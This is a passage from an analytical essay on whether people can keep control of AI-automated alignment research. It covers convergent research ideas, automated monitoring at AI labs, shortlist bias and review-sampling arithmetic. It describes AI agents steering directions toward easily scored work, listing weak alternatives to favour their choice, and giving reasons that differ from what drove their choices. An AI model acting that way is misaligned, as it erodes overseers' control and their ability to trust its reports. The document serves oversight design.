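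Only 10.5% of the AI ideas asked a research question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. This fits Kanke's finding that agents tend to write down the obvious follow-up experiments first. The result is less worrying than it would be with a human comparison, because Tang and Yang didn't report how often human follow-up papers ask new questions, and many of those presumably also apply a new method to an old question.

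All the prompts included instructions to produce novel ideas. The prompt for a system called Agent Laboratory specified ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Of all the systems, Agent Laboratory produced the ideas furthest from the starting papers, almost as far as human work, but its ideas were also the most similar to one another, with a similarity score of 0.541. The agents apparently all moved away from the papers in much the same directions. The prompt may not explain this, because the system also differs from the others in other ways.

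The gap is real by these measures, but I wouldn't lean too hard on its size.

Language models write in a more uniform style than people do, which could put their ideas closer together in this kind of space even when the content differs. A human paper may also cite one of the starting papers in passing and be about something else, which would exaggerate how far people move from the starting papers. Four of the five models were small and open. The fifth, GPT-5.4, is more capable, and its ideas resembled human papers that were later cited about as often as the real follow-up work. But its ideas were the least varied of the five models'.

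### Where AI tools have taken human scientists

Scientists who use AI as a tool may be narrowing their range of topics too. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Samples of the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of the others. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, which gave them a strong incentive to keep using it.

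The team found that scientists tended to use AI where data was available, and that a topic's popularity and funding had little to do with it. This is a milder form of the critics' worry, in which people drift towards the questions their tools can answer.

Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suspect that more of the papers building on AI work overlap without their authors knowing. So these scientists were less aware of each other's work, as Zollman recommends in hard cases, but their work lacked the variety this was supposed to produce.

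Most of this work used older machine learning, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations, though the results depend heavily on how the researchers used AI. The two studies can both be right, because papers that each score as new can still be new in similar ways, and so cover little ground as a collection, which is what Hao and colleagues measured.

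### Which direction models prefer

Trehan and Chopra tested more directly whether models share preferences about direction. They gave eight models 80 pairs of options, each pairing the next step recommended in a paper with a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Individual models chose the recommended step both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%.

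The models rejected the authors' direction on the same pairs far more often than chance would explain. There were 169 cases in which a model chose the alternative both times. If the models had been independent, with each equally likely to do this on any pair, about 73 of the 80 pairs would have had at least one such case, and about 11 would have had four or more. The actual numbers were 45 and 24.

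Shared training could explain this agreement, but so could the pairs themselves. Some of the alternatives may have been better, in which case sensible people would have agreed on them too. Trehan and Chopra ran a pilot in which ten people picked the authors' direction 61% of the time, but ten people are too few to tell. When Trehan and Chopra rephrased the question in four ways, the models mostly held to their preferences, keeping on average between 67% and 81% of their choices against the authors.

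The models often chose a new method over better infrastructure or data, or passed over a new method to test whether the existing one scaled or generalised. Trehan and Chopra don't adjust for how often each kind of choice was available, so this pattern describes the disagreements but isn't yet evidence of a bias. If such a bias exists, it would leave part of a field unexplored however many agents worked in it.

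### What benchmarks leave behind

Agents also tend to share a measure of success. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when a whole field selects ideas by benchmark score, ideas that don't yet score well can't survive. They borrow the biological term exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later becomes important for another. For instance, some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became ear bones. Similarly, Riemann's geometry of 1854 had no use in physics until Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later.

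Their examples from AI are more relevant. Around 2000, support vector machines, a rival method of machine learning, beat neural networks on benchmarks, so researchers switched to them. This was reasonable at the time, but neural networks became the basis of modern AI once there was enough data and computing power. Similarly, researchers had early versions of neural machine translation by 1997, but these systems didn't look competitive until about 2014 because they had to match older statistical systems that had been tuned for years.

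These stories also support the view that poor choices get corrected. Both fields recovered, and benchmarks helped by making it obvious when neural networks had pulled ahead. Lotfi and colleagues accept this about translation. The stories also cover only neglected ideas that eventually worked, and there must be many more that people pursued for decades without success. But the examples do show that recovery depended on a few people continuing with an approach that was losing. A programme that reassigned every agent to the leading approach would have had none left to do that.

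Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse for safety, because people have to work out through discussion what would count as a safe or aligned system, whereas the quality of a translation doesn't depend on the benchmark. This seems overstated for some safety questions, since a model either lied about finishing its work or didn't. It is more convincing for the question of which failures matter most. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks, but use several kinds of evaluation side by side and protect some long-term funding and publishing from all of them.

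### Trying many directions instead of choosing well

There are two reasons to be more optimistic. The first is that models don't all agree. Any two of Trehan and Chopra's eight models gave the same kind of response on 51% to 80% of pairs, with an average of 62%. All three pairings of models from the same developer were above that average. One case asked what to do next with a method for adapting language models that had done well. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed testing whether it generalised and dismissed the authors' plan to build it into existing software as engineering. Gemini 3 Pro chose the authors' plan, on the grounds that it would show whether the method was useful in practice. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 and an open OpenAI model drew opposite conclusions from the same success rates. A company that used models from several developers would get some of this variety with very little effort.

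The second reason is that experiments are cheap. At the $3 per experiment in Kanke's study, a company could list fifty directions and assign each to a different agent, including those that every model tends not to choose. This would remove much of the problem in the 20-agent calculation, since the agents would no longer choose their own directions.

How much fifty short trials help depends on which of Kitcher's two kinds of method the directions resemble. The trials will identify directions in which a lone agent can make useful progress in a few days, but not those that need many agents working for months. Neural networks around 2000 would probably have failed such a trial.

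Agents may also give up before they have learned anything from a cheap trial. Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in practice runs, so in their main experiment they barred the agents from starting to write a paper for the first 48 hours. A second agent could lift this restriction if it judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed too early. A company could set a stricter minimum for each direction, but even if each experiment is cheap, it would have to decide how long to persist with a direction that isn't working.

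## Whether people can keep control of the research agenda

OpenAI and Anthropic say that people there still decide which research directions to start and which to drop. Both companies published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI now does. The figures cover AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence of who chooses the direction of alignment research.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

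OpenAI says plainly in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "People still set our research priorities". It says people also judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it now has an automated "research intern", meaning a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Under this definition, someone else has already chosen the problem, so reaching the milestone doesn't show whether the system would choose good problems.

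OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents wrote by phase of research. One phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. It made up a minimal share of the text, which fits the claim that people set the priorities but isn't strong evidence for it. The share would be small even if researchers followed every recommendation the agents made, because a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

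Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

These terms come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The paper lists over sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Level 5 is full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a system at that level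 as one that would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

So "leads" describes how Claude carries out a task after somebody has asked for it. Neither Mint nor Raj reports whether Anthropic's index includes deciding what to work on as a task. If it doesn't, the 26% covers only execution. If it does, a rating of "leads" for that task would mean that Claude does most of the deciding and a person approves it.

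Anthropic has published one direct but very coarse measure of its research direction, which is the share of its computing power for AI research and development that goes to safety work. In a sample week in July, that share was about 6% overall and about 12% for research and development driven by AI. Raj repeats the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. The figures also don't show which safety problems the computing power was used for.

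Each company measured its own work. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI describes its own ratings on the scale as quite subjective. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

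METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Readers outside the company can't work through most of METR's reasons for its conclusions.

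### How agents can end up setting direction

A company can require people to set the priorities and still lose much of its control over direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise.

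That division is probably healthy for a lot of software, but in research the two kinds of decision are harder to separate. In the invented project to make a model less deceptive, the company decided what to do and the agent decided how. But by choosing to count false claims of finished work on a particular set of coding tasks, the agent also decided what "less deceptive" would mean.

Suppose the company starts a second project on deception. The agent reads the first write-up and keeps the same measure so that the results are comparable. It reuses the 1,000 coding tasks because they are ready, and it stops when it beats the earlier score. Three more projects do the same. The company now has a research programme on false claims about coding work, although nobody decided that this was the most important kind of deception. A reviewer of any one of the five projects would have had little reason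 to object.

Convenience can redirect people's research too. On August 7, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning work the company analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% the following week. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had a good reason for the restriction, but it also moved researchers to models that were easier to run. Agents would presumably do the same if some environments gave faster results.

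People can also lose control of direction by choosing from lists that agents have drafted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the sensible next projects have results that are easy to score and half don't. Each month an agent drafts a shortlist of five, and a research director picks one. She would rather have a project of the second kind. If the agent drafts without favouring either kind, 97% of its lists contain at least one. If nine out of ten projects it drafts are easy to score, the share of lists with at least one of the other kind is

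$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

In most months the director can't pick the kind of project she wants, although she is free to choose any project on the list. She may never notice, because all five look reasonable. An agent trained on rewards for results that pass checks could easily acquire such a preference. The director can protect herself to some extent if, before opening the list, she writes down what she would do. This takes a few minutes, but it works only while she knows the field well enough to have ideas of her own.

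The problem gets worse in the later stage of automation, when agents propose most of the directions and people act like a funding body.

### How much a reviewer can read

In June, Anthropic described a future in which AI keeps making research more efficient but people still control the direction of research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in this scenario, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and that Anthropic sees itself on this path. Each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now.

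Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. This is sensible for code because running the program will expose many of the mistakes a reviewer misses. If a company handled a backlog of research proposals the same way, it would hand much of the choice of direction to a model, though its staff might see the change as a way to clear the backlog.

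The same thing has happened with monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These monitors look for threats, including some that develop slowly across several agents. They would not block an agent that spent a month on a pointless question while staying within its permissions.

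A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of what human review of direction could achieve. Suppose agents submit 1,000 research proposals and a reviewer needs half an hour for each. Reading them all would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. A random sample of 50 takes 25 hours. If 2% of proposals are badly chosen, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

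$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The reviewer also has to recognise a bad choice when she sees one. If she recognises 60% of them, the chance that she finds at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.6)^{50} \approx 0.45$$

People judge research poorly before it is done, so 60% may be too high. The company could measure the rate by planting proposals it knows to be bad. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for errors, in which one team has an agent hide mistakes in a body of research and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

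Reading more proposals helps only if the reviewer's misses are independent. If all the bad proposals make the same mistake, such as relying on a flawed measure of honesty, a reviewer who doesn't understand that mistake will miss it however many proposals they read.

| Proposals read | Hours | Chance of finding a bad one if misses are independent | Chance if all the bad ones share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
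| 50 | 25 | 45% | 38% |
| 250 | 125 | 95% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | Almost 100% | 60% |

Copies of one model will often make the same mistake, so the last column is probably closer to what a reviewer would face. A reviewer who has read 250 proposals gains almost nothing by reading more. Adding a second reviewer with a different background would help more.

False alarms are a further difficulty. If the reviewer also objects to 10% of the good proposals, then in a sample of 50 she will object on average to about five good proposals and 0.6 bad ones, so roughly nine in ten of her objections would be wrong. The agents' supervisors might soon start to ignore her, with some justification.

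Sampling is still worthwhile because it lets a company estimate how common poor choices are and whether they are increasing. But even reading every proposal won't show the reviewer a direction that no agent proposed.

### Rejected options and written forecasts

One way to examine agents' choice of direction is to have them record the options they considered and why they rejected some of them, so that a reviewer can judge each choice against its alternatives. These records take longer for a person to read than for an agent to write, but the reviewer doesn't have to read every entry, because the most useful information is in the pattern across many projects. For example, a simple count would show if agents had rejected 700 out of 1,000 options on the grounds that the results couldn't be scored automatically.

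However, the stated reason may not be what drove the choice. An agent under review could also learn to list a few weak alternatives that make its favourite look good, and it can't list an option it never thought of. An outside evaluator might also have trouble publishing such a record, since a list of promising ideas that a company hasn't pursued could be very useful to a competitor. The record would be an obvious candidate for the kind of redaction METR described.

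It also helps if the agent forecasts how likely each result is before an experiment starts, and writes down what the company should do in each case. If the company should do the same thing whatever the result, the experiment probably isn't worth running, and a reviewer can see that before anyone spends money on it. Once the results are in, reviewers can also compare them with the forecasts to judge whether the agent understands its research area.

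They shouldn't become a target, though. Under the Brier score, which Kanke used for the forecasts in RTASTE, lower is better, and an agent whose probabilities are exactly right has an expected score of

$$p(1 - p)$$

on an experiment that succeeds with probability *p*. If it runs only experiments that are 95% likely to succeed, it will score about 0.05. If it runs experiments that could go either way, it will score 0.25, although those usually teach people more. A company that rewarded low scores would get a lot of predictable experiments. It can avoid this by comparing forecasters only on the same set of experiments.

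### Separate teams with the same brief

A company can also give several teams the same brief and see which directions they choose. The brief has to leave room for disagreement, as "find out whether the next model is safe to deploy" does and "raise this score" mostly doesn't. Each team should commit to a plan before it sees the others'. If two teams choose very different directions, people know where to spend their limited reading time.

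This takes few resources if the teams only write plans, and many if they also carry them out. The main weakness is that agreement proves little when the teams run on the same model. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, nine agents that began without suggestions quickly converged on a few ideas. Using models from different developers would help, as would including a team of people, who don't share the agents' training. A direction that every team misses would still go unnoticed.

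### Funding some projects by lot

A company never learns what its rejected projects would have produced, and of these methods, only a lottery addresses that problem. The company sets aside part of its budget for projects drawn at random from the proposals its reviewers turned down.

Even a small lottery can show whether reviewers are able to spot bad proposals. The funder in the earlier example, which supports 200 of 1,000 proposals, couldn't tell this from its records. If its reviewers have this skill, 15% of the rejected proposals would have succeeded, compared with 50% if they don't. Suppose the funder gives ten of its 200 places to rejected proposals drawn by lot. The chance that at least four of the ten succeed is about 5% if the reviewers are skilled and about 83% if they aren't, so the result would usually show which is true. If the reviewers are skilled, the funder has given up about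 three successes out of 100 to learn this.

The odds are much worse when most of the value comes from a few exceptional projects. If one rejected direction in 100 would have changed the field, ten draws have less than a 10% chance of including it. A company can use a lottery to learn whether its reviewers are rejecting a lot of decent work, but a lottery is a poor way to search for a single neglected idea. The company also has to give the selected projects enough time, or directions that start slowly will fail for lack of it.

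Funders have used partial lotteries to choose among human researchers' proposals for over a decade. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced one in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide only whether each proposal is viable and potentially transformative, and the council picks winners at random from those that pass. In its Experiment! programme, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany had a jury pick some projects and drew others by lot from the remaining applications that were good enough. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its reviewers can't separate applications at the funding line. Pier's team, whose recreated NIH panels agreed so little, also recommended a modified lottery.

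The evidence from these schemes is mostly about whether researchers accept them. Liu, Choy and colleagues surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme and published the results in 2020. Of the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% didn't. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% against. Support was higher among those who had won. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

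This doesn't show whether a lottery picks better or worse research than a panel does. The German design is more useful for that, because the funder can compare the jury's choices with projects drawn by lot. A company with automated researchers should probably copy that design. Agents don't mind losing a draw, so the company can ignore fairness, which takes up much of the debate among human applicants.

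### Scoring the choice later

In the last of these methods, a company writes down why it chose a direction and which alternatives it turned down. A year or two later, it asks people who weren't involved whether the choice was good. The grading itself is inexpensive, and it comes closer than any forecast to measuring what the company cares about.

But by then the agent that made the choice will probably be out of use. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, so a two-year-old grade would describe a system very unlike the current one. The grades would be more useful for judging the people and procedures involved, which change more slowly. They also cover only the directions the company chose, unless a lottery has added some that it didn't choose.

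Researchers have tried parts of most of these methods on AI systems, though usually for some other purpose.

| Method | Closest trial so far | What the trial left out |
|---|---|---|
| Record of rejected options | Kanke's agents ranked five experiments from most to least worth pursuing | Every option was the agent's own and came from one given paper |
| Written forecasts | Kanke's agents forecast the results of 415 experiments | Whether those results would be worth having |
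| Separate teams | Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel on each alignment failure | The agents had no choice of problem or measure |
| Lottery | Foster and colleagues compared their preference model with random choice | All the candidates were solutions to one fixed task |
| Delayed scoring | Jiang, and the *IdeaTaste* team, compared AI proposals with later human papers | Nobody carried out the proposals |

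Foster and colleagues found that choosing at random did only slightly worse than the preference model, which bears directly on the case for lotteries. But all 15 candidates came from a capable model working on a clear task, and choosing at random between whole research agendas could be much more wasteful.

### Replaying old projects and condensing new ones

Bowkis and colleagues propose two further methods. One is a backtest, in which researchers would take the full record of a completed project, including meeting notes, drafts and code, and cut it off partway through. An agent would then continue the project, and the researchers would compare its progress with the human team's.

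Unlike a backtest based on citations, this would show the options people had at the time and what they knew about each. It also avoids the long wait for a score. Anthropic's June post describes a small version that tests the choice of the next step in a research session. But if the agent takes a different route from the human team, the record doesn't contain the outcome, so someone has to run the agent's version or guess how it would have gone. The project also has to be too recent for the agent to have read about it. And if the record starts after the team had settled on its problem, the test misses the most important choice, which is the choice of problem. To test that choice, a team would have to keep notes from its earliest meetings, including those on projects it abandoned.

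The other proposal, which Bowkis and colleagues call compactification, is meant to reduce how much reviewers have to read. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers that preserve as many of its findings as possible. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would give the condensed version a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

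This is better than asking an agent to pick the ten most important papers, because the score provides some check on what the agent left out. If it works, people could examine ten papers thoroughly instead of skimming 1,000. They might also notice patterns in the research direction that are hard to see across 1,000 papers, such as all ten papers measuring honesty in the same way.

However, the score measures only faithfulness to the original research. If the 1,000 papers rest on a false assumption, the best condensed version will reproduce the conclusions that follow from it. Leaving out a question that none of the papers addressed doesn't lower any score, because there is no conclusion to predict. The agents might also settle on a way of writing that another model can use but people find hard to follow, so the developers would have to test the condensed papers on human readers as well. Bowkis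 and colleagues list both methods as ideas for future research and report no trials of either.
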